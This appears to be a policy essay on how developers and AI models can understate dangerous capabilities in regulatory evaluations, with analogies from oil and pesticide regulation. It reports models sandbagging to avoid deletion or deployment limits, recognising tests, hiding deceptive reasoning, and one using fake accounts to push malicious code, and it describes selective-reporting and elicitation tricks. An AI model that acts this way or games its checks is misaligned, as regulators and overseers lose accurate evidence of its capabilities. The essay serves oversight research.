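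The usual approval standard is too lenient for very profitable drugs. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical $10 million trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses an average of $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains an average of $40 million. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. Reducing the chance of a false approval to 0.5% would make testing a useless drug unprofitable again. According to *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), which checks its model against drug-approval data, the standard affects what applicants report as well as who applies.

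In these theories, the cost of the trial deters bluffers, but AI tests can be cheap. If a test costs €1,000 and release is worth €20 million, Tetenov's formula gives a significance level of 0.005%. A developer would need 94 failures in a row to exclude a break-in rate of one in ten at that level, compared with 29 at the 5% level. That is still easy to arrange with automated tests.

Bates and colleagues also replace the pass mark with a sliding scale. They score the evidence with an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the product is bad, and cap the applicant's profit at the cost of the trial multiplied by this number. On average, the owner of a bad product then gets back no more than it paid. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to applicants who watch the results come in and stop whenever they like. It uses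 a running score that gives a bad product at most a 1/*a* chance of reaching level *a*, or 5% for a level of 20, however long the tests go on. A developer therefore can't expect to profit from a bad product by testing until it gets a lucky streak.

None of this deals with weak elicitation. Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant takes no hidden action that affects the outcome. That is reasonable for a well-run clinical trial, because a company can't easily make a useless drug cure patients. But a developer can make a capable model fail by withholding a tool. If this reduces the model's success rate in the test from 10% to 0.1%, the model has a 91% chance of failing all 94 attempts.

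### Do low scores hurt sales?

The main argument against worrying about this incentive is that low scores may drive customers away. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that developers use benchmarks to advertise, so customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. In the example above, a developer that understates its model's capability loses money overall once the lost business exceeds €6.5 million, which is only 3.25% of sales for a company that sells €200 million of access to its model each year.

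This argument is strong for general benchmarks if customers see the same score as the regulator, but they may not. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish providers' arguments, and a low forecast filed in January won't hurt sales if the finished model does well in June. A developer can also report two different scores honestly. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro came from elaborate set-ups, such as taking the best of eight answers after showing the model 32 examples. The developer could advertise a score like that and give the regulator the result of a single plain run. A regulator that compared the two scores could at least ask why they differ.

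Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens, so a developer loses almost nothing by reporting a low score on a biological-weapons test, and may advertise the score as a sign of safety. If the developer in the example loses no business, understating its score gains it €6.5 million and remains profitable until the chance of discovery reaches 53%. Hacking is a partial exception because security companies pay for models that find flaws, and the skill overlaps with ordinary programming. The ability to automate AI research overlaps even more with what customers buy.

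The commercial argument against underperforming is therefore stronger under the EU procedure, which compares general ability, than it would have been under California's abandoned exemption. It is weakest where the feared capability has no market.

### Which developers gain most

The temptation depends on how much a lower score would change the decision. The developers in this table are invented, and they all face the costs and the 10% chance of discovery from the first example.

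| Developer | Chance of release, full elicitation | Chance of release, weak elicitation | Average gain from understating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly mediocre model | 90% | 95% | −€2.5 million |
| Borderline model | 30% | 70% | +€4.5 million |
| Leading model | 0% | 2% | −€3.1 million |

A leading developer has no plausible case for rebuttal under the EU rule, and it would lose far more business than the table assumes if it pretended to be mediocre. A firm far behind the frontier can report its true results and expect to be released from the presumption. The temptation to underperform is strongest for a firm whose model is just over the compute threshold but whose honest results would put it close to the most advanced models. The Commission would also find a low score believable from a firm so close to the threshold.

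Under the companies' own safety frameworks, the leading companies are the ones with borderline results, because their models reach the capability thresholds first. They also judge their own evidence, so a low score makes release nearly certain. If their safeguards aren't ready, *S* includes the delay to a flagship product, which probably gives them a stronger motive to understate their models' capabilities than any firm covered by Article 52 has.

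### Reasons to look dangerous

Some incentives favor high scores. A developer may welcome the publicity of a model that sounds dangerous, because it also sounds powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stricter safeguards to models that they weren't sure had crossed a threshold, so companies don't always choose the reading of their results that requires the least of them. Caution, fear of liability and a desire for publicity could each explain those decisions. But a company can get publicity without accepting the extra duties, by announcing impressive hacking results and still concluding that the model is below its critical threshold.

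Liability makes understating riskier, since lawyers for the victims of an accident would ask for the tests the developer left out. But this works only if someone traces the harm to the model. Liability may also discourage testing, because a company with a record of a dangerous result can't plausibly plead ignorance. In *No news is good news*, a model of corporate disclosure, liability also leads investors to treat silence as good news, because they expect the risk of lawsuits to force bad news out, yet any firm can stay silent.

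Staff can expose a dishonest test. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, along with statistical analysis, to catch developers that train a model to do badly on a benchmark. Such a scheme needs several people to cooperate, whereas a developer could lower the score without any conspiracy by stopping elicitation a week early.

Much weak testing probably results from time pressure rather than strategy. Full elicitation takes weeks, the release date is fixed, and the evaluation team is waiting for the final version of the model. Penalties do little to deter a developer that never considered gaining from a low score. The errors still mostly lower scores, and incentives can make this worse without anyone planning to cheat. If a hacking score is high enough to trigger expensive safeguards, somebody will check it for mistakes, but a score well below that level may go straight into the report.

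### Rules without an exit

If a law gives developers no way to be released from their legal status, as in California, New York and Illinois, the chance of release is zero whatever the score. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so a developer has no reason to understate its model's capabilities to change that status. It may still have a reason to understate them under its own safety framework.

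Developers are instead tempted to avoid triggering the presumption. A developer can under-count its training compute, for instance by leaving out a later round of fine-tuning. This is riskier for the developer than weak elicitation because the firm that rented out the chips has its own records, and counting compute leaves less room for judgment than deciding whether a tester tried hard enough.

A developer can also stay below the threshold legally. A company that had planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁶. Cutting compute by less than 6% would probably make little difference to the model, but the company would face no penalty and the regulator would have no oversight of a model almost as capable as the ones it supervises. A right to rebut reduces the incentive to do this, because a developer above the threshold could still avoid supervision by rebutting the presumption.

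Rules without an exit can also backfire for reasons unrelated to thresholds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a minimum safety level that companies can't evade. If a weak minimum applies only to the firms that adapt a model for particular uses, the original developer can do less safety work and leave it to them, and the final product may be less safe than with no rule. Nobody in this model can misreport safety, so it can't show whether adding an exit would make matters worse.

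The case for removing the right to rebut is strongest when the duties are as light as they are in those three states, since a rebuttal procedure may cost both sides more than it saves. If the duties cost €20 million, a law without that right would impose a real burden on developers of harmless models and give developers a stronger reason to stay just below the threshold. The size of these effects is an empirical question, and the conduct of banks that measure their own risks and polluters that measure their own emissions is better evidence than invented figures.

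## How do evaluations come to understate a capability, and can outsiders tell?

A developer that wants a low score can usually get one without reporting a false number. Producing a score takes many small decisions, and the developer can make each one in the way that lowers it. The model may also underperform on purpose, which can mislead the developer as badly as the regulator.

### The developer's choices

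Hobbhahn and colleagues, who proposed the benchmark formula for identifying the most advanced models, also list ways a developer might try to stay below the threshold. It can make the model less competent, either on every benchmark or only on the one where a lower score reduces the total most, or it can leave the model unchanged and under-elicit its capabilities.

These options differ in how much they harm the developer's product. A developer that makes its model worse at everything has a worse product to sell, and its claim to have a mediocre model is then true. Making the model worse on a single test does less harm. Under-elicitation does none, because customers still get the full model.

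To stop developers from training a model to fail, Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether it raises or lowers the score. The regulator could also keep some questions secret. If a model gets 40% of the public questions right and 60% of similar secret ones, its developer should have to explain the difference. But this comparison would miss a model trained to do badly in the whole subject, because it would do badly on both sets.

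The fixed test procedure described earlier is meant to address under-elicitation, and it leaves evaluators few choices on the question-and-answer tests. For agent tests, it requires only that the model have a command line, Python and a code-editing tool, with the aim that the result not be "terribly underelicited". That standard is too low for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker will give the model more than those three tools.

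Where no fixed procedure applies, the developer also decides which version of the model to test, which tools to give it, how much computing to allow for each attempt and which runs to report. Companies keep several versions of a model, and one that refuses dangerous questions can score zero on them, as the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss did. A small computing budget can end an attempt before the model has finished. An honest team faces the same decisions, so a regulator can't tell much from a score of 4 tasks out of 50 alone.

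### The best of ten runs

Suppose a regulator will release a model that succeeds in at most 5 of 50 break-in attempts. One model has a true success rate of 20%, so it should succeed about ten times and keep its duties. The chance that it passes by luck is the sum of the probabilities of 0 to 5 successes:

Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 4.8%, for *k* from 0 to 5

A developer that runs the whole test ten times and reports only the lowest score passes if any run does. If each run has a 4.8% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39%. With 15 runs, it is more than 50%.

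The regulator receives an authentic log of 50 real attempts. The log omits only the number of runs, but the outcome depends on it. If the developer had to pool all ten runs, the model would have about 100 successes in 500 attempts, when the limit is 50. Its chance of passing would be less than one in ten million.

A little under-elicitation makes selective reporting far more effective:

| Model's success rate in the test | Chance that one run passes | Chance that the best of ten passes |
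|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 15% | 22% | 92% |
| 10% | 62% | Over 99.9% |

Withholding one useful tool could plausibly lower a success rate from 20% to 15%. In a single run, the model would still fail to win release about four times out of five, but with ten runs it would nearly always win release. An investigator who looked at only the missing tool or only the extra runs might think it a minor lapse.

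Engineers may run a test ten times for innocent reasons, such as a crash, a corrected scoring error, or a newer version of the model. Reruns bias the reported result when the scores influence which run the engineers report, so choosing the run before seeing any results avoids the bias.

### How far better testing raises a score

Honest testers also miss a good deal of what a system can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It found that scaffolding remained a key factor in what the best systems could do, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British trade association techUK. METR's finding about elicitation on long tasks and DeepSeek v4 Flash's gains from a larger computing budget, both described earlier,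 also suggest that measured capability depends on how a system is tested.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single worked example raised one model's score on GPQA-diamond by ten percentage points and a small reference model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by ten points, although neither model was sandbagging. Gaps of about that size were enough to change the classification in the earlier benchmark example.

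A regulator can't correct for understated scores by adding ten points to each one, because the gap between measured and actual capability varies with the model and the task. If she retests a model and it scores ten points higher than the developer reported, she has good reason to use her own figure. But she has very little reason to accuse anyone, because the difference doesn't show why the developer's score was lower.

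### What reviewers found in company reports

Readers can seldom check these choices from published safety reports, as the Future of Life Institute's comparison showed. Some of the most detailed outside reviews are of Anthropic, which has let METR read non-public versions of its risk reports.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, apparently the same 16-person survey it had used to declare that Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold. METR criticized the size of the sample, the coarseness of the answers and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing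 answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

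If the developer bore the burden of persuasion, Anthropic would have lost on that record despite being right. I think that outcome is correct, because a regulator doesn't know in advance which conclusions are true and so can't accept weak evidence only for the true ones.

METR was less critical of another report on the same model, which covered the risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though METR wanted more analysis in places. Its complaints therefore don't show a pattern of misrepresentation.

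In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

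That makes the case for safety depend heavily on capability tests. If models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, underestimating what they can do removes most of the reason for thinking them safe.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their text or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

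The August report's section on automated research came closer to a dispute about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than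 two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it's hard to call it false. But it placed the company on one side of a threshold without mentioning that the estimate was uncertain and close to that threshold. A regulator who read only the public version would have had no reason to ask how close the estimate was.

Readers can't judge the disagreement for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is believable, was that the material could help competitors move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

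These reviews mostly test the arguments of one company, which chose to give the reviewers access. They can't show whether developers that publish less have better or worse evidence.

### Weak tests and proven intent

METR's reviews don't prove that anyone at Anthropic wanted a wrong answer. The miscounted survey response could easily be a clerical error. Anthropic has also reported mistakes that made it look worse. According to rud.is, the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers (software that screens what a model is asked or writes), which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The wording "not yet by a factor of 2" was presumably deliberate, but it could reflect either legal caution or dishonesty.

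There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI developer deliberately lowering a score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe how a developer could do it but name none that has. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists companies in other industries that designed products to behave differently under test. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the list also includes smartphones that ran faster when software recognised a common benchmark. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them months later, after a firmware update.

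The lack of known AI cases is only weak evidence that developers don't understate capabilities. Printer owners could discover that their printers had stopped accepting cheap ink, but customers can't tell from using a model that its developer lowered a score by stopping elicitation early, because the model they use behaves the same. The legal incentive is also new. The European Commission's enforcement powers over large models began only in August 2026, so developers have had little time to abuse a rebuttal and get caught.

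An investigator can prove that the testing was weak by testing the model better, but to prove intent they would need evidence other than the score, such as messages between engineers, records of unreported runs or testimony from someone who was present.

### An audit with known answers

Researchers can measure how well outsiders detect sandbagging only if they already know which models are sandbagging. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI built such a set of models for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025).

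A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models for the final game. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar answered like a much smaller model on many kinds of test, while Oak did this only on hacking exercises. The other three models were benign, but the red team had made them confusing. Maple sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning, Baobab used far too many double negatives, and Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look bigger.

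A "blue team" of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had the models' weights and test results, and a small model it knew to be benign. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each model that was sandbagging and at 50% or less for each model that wasn't, with evidence a referee could follow.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only Oak correctly. It was more than 90% sure that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

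One false alarm came from an AI agent that the team used to read transcripts, which found Baobab's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Another was Yew, which the team distrusted because it performed no better than the small reference model. Yew was in fact that same model with padding. The Commission could make a similar mistake when it compares a model's scores with its training compute, because a developer that wasted its compute on a badly designed training run would produce a model that looked very much like Yew.

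Probes were the most useful method in this phase, though the blue team didn't trust them. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also produced high readings, and the team couldn't find a clean way to correct for this.

In the second phase, the blue team could spend up to 80 more person-hours and train the models. It trained a suspect model on one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. That single demonstration restored Cedar's full performance, raising it above the level the password had unlocked. The team now identified Cedar and cleared Maple, but it also lowered its estimate for Oak to 49%, losing the one model it had got right before. It finished with two correct out of five, slightly below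 the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking exercise. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have convinced the blue team that Oak was sandbagging. But the password that turned off the sandbagging raised the score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training came from something else. The size of a jump after training is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was sandbagging.

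The ten-point gain in Baobab's score misled the blue team for the same reason. The team took it as a sign of concealment and kept accusing a benign model.

False alarms matter less to a regulator deciding on a rebuttal than they did to the blue team. She wants to know what the model can do, and the higher score is the better measurement whether or not the lower one was deliberate. False alarms become serious only if she accuses the model or its developer of deceit. The researchers found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it, and they recommend that developers train models on the kind of task being tested before relying on a low score.

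Outsiders can't use this method, though, unless the developer gives them access to train the model. The demonstrations also have to match the hidden skill. Training on other tasks restored much of Cedar's performance but didn't work against Oak's narrower sandbagging, and training meant to remove refusals didn't restore either model's performance. The blue team could borrow its demonstrations from a stronger model, but no stronger model exists when testing the strongest one in the world. Human experts would have to write the demonstrations instead, and for some biological tasks a correct demonstration would itself be dangerous.

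The researchers also list reasons not to generalise too far. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, and sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to spot. But a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms to pursue a goal of its own. Both sandbaggers were versions of the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms. Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often detection works.

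### When a model recognises the test

Ordinary models have also sandbagged when a test gave them a reason to. O'Brien describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note warning that high-scoring models would be deleted. Although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself, o3 worked out all the correct answers in its reasoning and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

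Claude 3.7 came close to doing the same in an example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce. It found documentation stating that a high biology score would prevent its deployment, and planned to give enough wrong answers to stay below 50%. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of whether it would cheat, and submitted the right answers.

The researchers built a motive to sandbag into both tests, so the results don't measure how often models sandbag in ordinary evaluations. But a real dangerous-capability evaluation may contain a weaker version of the same motive. Safety frameworks are public, and a model that has read them could infer that a high score on questions about pathogens leads to restrictions.

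To underperform deliberately on an evaluation, a model would first have to recognise it, and models have become good at this. According to O'Brien, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests, up from 72% for its predecessor. Yet the share of interactions in which it disclosed that it thought it was being tested was only 2.3%, down from 11%. An evaluator who searches the transcripts for remarks about tests will therefore miss most cases of recognition.

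Kovařík and colleagues use a calculation to show how much a test depends on the model not recognising it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant is malicious, and a malicious one writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the assistant is malicious are 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, which is less than 1 in 20,000. But a malicious assistant that always recognised a test would write secure code in all 1,000, so the clean record would leave the odds even.

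Partial recognition also greatly weakens the evidence. If the assistant recognised 80% of the tests, only the other 200 would count. The odds that it was malicious would then be 0.99²⁰⁰ to 1, a probability of about 12%. The same calculation applies to a model that hides a skill.

Even well-informed testers disagree about whether good results are genuine. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models realising they were being tested. Although that dispute is about behaviour rather than capability, a low score on a capability test also raises the question of whether the result is genuine.

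### Less reasoning to read

Researchers understood what o3 and Claude 3.7 were doing because they could read each model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This evidence is getting weaker. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor had declined in AISI's tests of unreleased models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some had declined faster than AISI expected.

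One measure of a model's unwritten reasoning is how hard a mathematics problem it can solve without showing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. Both times are estimates, but the difference is large, and many questions in a multiple-choice science test take less than 40 minutes. A model that can find the right answer this way may also be able to choose a wrong one deliberately without writing down why.

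AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were told to omit the content, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted.

Safety researchers had complained about Astra before AISI published its figures. They believed it did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. In November, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better basic training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing.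 Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase its control over what it writes. The team expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Developers can make deception harder to detect by trying to train it out of a model. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised o3 for reasoning that showed deception. The model eventually learned to hide the signs but continued to deceive.

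In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. But the limitations it lists for this argument include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes, and that its models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

### Honest developers with false evidence

If a model sandbags and nobody notices, its developer can submit an incorrect rebuttal in good faith. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an unacceptable outcome in which a system whose true hacking ability is "very high risk" receives a "medium risk" rating because it strategically underperformed.

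Many legal sanctions depend on what a person knew. The March 2024 version of California's SB 1047 required developers to certify their models under penalty of perjury, but perjury normally means stating something one knows to be false. A developer who unknowingly certified a sandbagging model would not have risked a perjury charge, so the clause gave honest developers no extra reason to look for the problem. The European Commission's guidelines handle this case better because the Commission can reverse an accepted rebuttal whether or not the provider knew its information was wrong, though the threat of a fine does not change the model's behaviour.

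Honest developers also become harder to distinguish from dishonest ones. An engineer might notice that a model makes oddly careless mistakes on questions about pathogens, but record the low score without investigating. She didn't arrange the score and doesn't know that it understates the model's ability, but her company still benefits from her lack of curiosity.

A developer can produce a sandbagging model without suspecting it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers wanted to weed out those that reproduced too quickly, so they checked reproduction rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly in every episode except those. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it fails a test of dangerous knowledge applies similar selection, so an attempt at unlearning could hide a capability instead of removing it.

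Since the developer carries the burden of proof under Article 52, it seems fair that doubt about whether the model was trying should count against the developer too. The developer could respond with what Balesni and colleagues call a scheming inability argument, which holds that the model can't understand its situation and plan a deception. That is easiest to argue for a weak model, which probably deserves its release anyway. A model near the frontier has knowledge of tests and a growing ability to reason unseen, so its developer would need to show that the score stayed low after serious attempts to raise it, including training on correct answers.

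## How do other safety laws divide the burden of proof?

Like AI regulators, regulators in older fields rely on tests that a company ran or paid for. US rules on used oil and pesticides, EU rules on industrial chemicals, and the approval of new drugs all put the burden of proof on the company. They differ in what the company must prove, which evidence counts, and whether it can keep selling in the meantime.

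### Used oil

A garage may be tempted to pour spent degreasing solvent into its drum of old engine oil, because the solvent is hazardous waste while used oil sent for recycling falls under lighter rules. Mixing is hard to prove afterwards. Brauer (2005), in *Guidance and Summary of Information Regarding the RCRA Used Oil Rebuttable Presumption*, explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore chose an objective test based on halogens, the family of elements that includes chlorine.

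The rule in eCFR's *§ 279.10 Applicability* presumes that used oil with more than 1,000 parts per million of halogens contains hazardous waste. Degreasing solvents can be mostly chlorine, so about 235 grams of the solvent tetrachloroethylene, less than a cupful, would push a 200-kilogram drum of clean oil over the limit. EPA explained in *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1992) that it had based the figure on probable mixing scenarios, and that its enforcement experience suggested oil above the limit most likely contained chlorinated waste.

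Whoever handles the oil bears the burden of proof and must manage it as hazardous waste unless they rebut the presumption. The handler can do so if appropriate sampling and laboratory analysis find none of the particular compounds found in hazardous wastes. If the analysis finds one, the handler can still show that it came from a source other than hazardous waste. Regulators accepted a manufacturer's data sheet showing that a grease had contained the solvent trichloroethylene from the start. One EPA regional office accepted that the chlorine in oil from ships came from sea salt, after a field test found less than 1,000 ppm of organic halogens.

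Data sheets are weaker evidence than laboratory results. Brauer points out that manufacturers generally don't have to list an ingredient that makes up 1% or less of a product, unless it causes cancer. A data sheet can therefore omit an ingredient present at ten times the level that triggers the presumption.

This rebuttal works because the laboratory test measures the solvent itself, whereas the total halogens that trigger the presumption are only a crude sign of it. Under the EU's presumption about AI models, the rebuttal evidence is less reliable than the trigger, because test scores are easier to manipulate than compute.

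Other people can also repeat the test cheaply. Under eCFR's *§ 279.63 Rebuttable presumption for used oil*, a company that burns the oil must determine whether its halogens exceed the limit, either by testing it or from knowledge of where it came from. Transporters and processors have similar duties. A garage that hides solvent in its oil therefore passes it to businesses that have their own reasons to check. Between 1994 and 2001, EPA's office for six Midwestern states received reports of 59 used-oil shipments containing undeclared PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

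EPA waived the presumption where companies would lose money by cheating. Some metalworking oils exceed 1,000 ppm without any solvent because they contain chlorinated additives. Users don't have to document that the additives are the cause if they have a contract to get the oil reclaimed for metalworking, because solvent would make the reclaimed oil less valuable. The waiver doesn't cover the same oil if it is turned into fuel, since EPA thought solvent might not reduce its value for burning. AI tests differ in the same way, since a low general score can reduce a developer's sales, while a low pathogen score hardly affects them.

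Even after a successful rebuttal, the oil remains subject to the ordinary used-oil rules. If it contains more than 4,000 ppm of halogens, whatever their source, it still fails the specification for fuel.

The rule has weaknesses. A handler can dilute a contaminated drum below 1,000 ppm with clean oil. The mixture is still legally hazardous waste, but the screening test no longer detects it, much as weak elicitation lowers a model's score without changing the model. EPA also has discretion over what counts as a "significant" concentration of a hazardous compound. Twenty years after EPA introduced the presumption, Brauer found no case law on how to apply it. Perhaps laboratory results settle most disputes out of court, or EPA rarely brings cases.

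### Pesticides: the right burden and the wrong default

Until Congress ended the practice in 1964, an American company could keep selling a challenged pesticide under a "protest registration" while the government tried to prove it ineffective or unsafe. According to the National Academies' *FIFRA and the RPAR Process*, a federal court held in 1971 that a manufacturer had to justify a pesticide's continued registration once there was a substantial question about its safety. EPA's *Pesticides; Procedural Regulations for Registration Review* (2006) puts the burden "at all times" on those who want a pesticide registered.

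EPA couldn't apply this principle to every product at once. In 1972 Congress had told it to reassess all existing pesticides, about 50,000 products, by 1976. Hornstein (1993) describes in *Regulating Pesticides* how the agency's lawyers won several early cases by concentrating on three facts: the chemical caused cancer in animals, many people were exposed to it, and pests were becoming resistant to it. EPA's scientists adapted this approach into a screening procedure called the Rebuttable Presumption Against Registration.

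The procedure began in 1975, and *Need For a Formal Risk/Benefit Review of the Pesticide Chlordane* (1980), by Congress's General Accounting Office, summarises it. Any one of several findings could trigger it, including evidence of cancer or mutations in people or laboratory animals, certain levels of short-term or long-term risk, and the lack of an antidote or emergency treatment. The manufacturer could argue that people's actual exposure didn't cause the harm, or that the study behind the presumption was invalid. EPA closed the case if the manufacturer succeeded; otherwise, it still had to weigh the pesticide's risks against its benefits before deciding whether to restrict or ban the pesticide.

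The manufacturer could usually keep selling the product until the process ended, so it gained from every month of delay. EPA issued about 35 of these notices in the late 1970s, and many of the cases took years. The review of the fungicide captan took nine years, the review of fungicides containing cadmium took ten, and the review of another group of fungicides took more than twelve. A manufacturer facing a ban could also demand a formal hearing, and these hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days. Hornstein argues that the prospect of these hearings pushed EPA to compromise with companies beforehand.

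The science was slow too. EPA might need more than 100 studies to assess one pesticide used on food, and experts could reasonably disagree about how to interpret many of them. But the law also gave manufacturers an incentive to delay. If EPA suspended a product because the manufacturer hadn't supplied data, it had to reinstate the product in full, without further penalty, once the data arrived.

In 1978 Congress required stronger evidence before EPA could open a case, and the procedure became known as Special Review, partly because the old name sounded like an indictment. The new procedure was no faster. By 1993 EPA had not opened a Special Review for five years and was instead negotiating privately with manufacturers over warnings and restrictions on product labels. These negotiations were quicker but harder for outsiders to follow. EPA eventually reviewed more than 100 pesticides, according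 to EPA's *Special Review Process*, but the procedure failed as a way to screen thousands of products within a few years.

Some pesticides that should have triggered the presumption never did. EPA's regulations required a review of any pesticide that caused cancer in animals. The insecticide chlordane had caused cancer in mice, but in 1978 EPA reached a settlement that allowed its main use, against termites, to continue without a review. The US Air Force had already found more than trace amounts of chlordane in 62% of the air samples it took in about 750 military homes. In 1980, GAO urged EPA to begin the review. The EU's compute threshold is better designed in this respect, because a developer that crosses it must notify the Commission even if no official has opened a case.

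Whether a company can benefit from delay matters at least as much as who formally has the burden of proof. A pesticide manufacturer had to prove its case but lost little while it failed to prove it. AI developers must meet the EU's extra duties while they wait for a decision, so delay costs them money and gives them a reason to submit good evidence early.

### Industrial Bio-Test and good laboratory practice

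Putting the burden on pesticide manufacturers also meant relying on their data. Many hired outside laboratories, the largest of which was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois. IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of the tests done by private laboratories in the country.

In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies and began checking others. A former assistant toxicologist later testified that loose rats had chewed the feet of caged test animals and that some dead animals had decomposed too badly to examine. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. He also testified to watching his supervisor invent body weights to fill gaps in a report.

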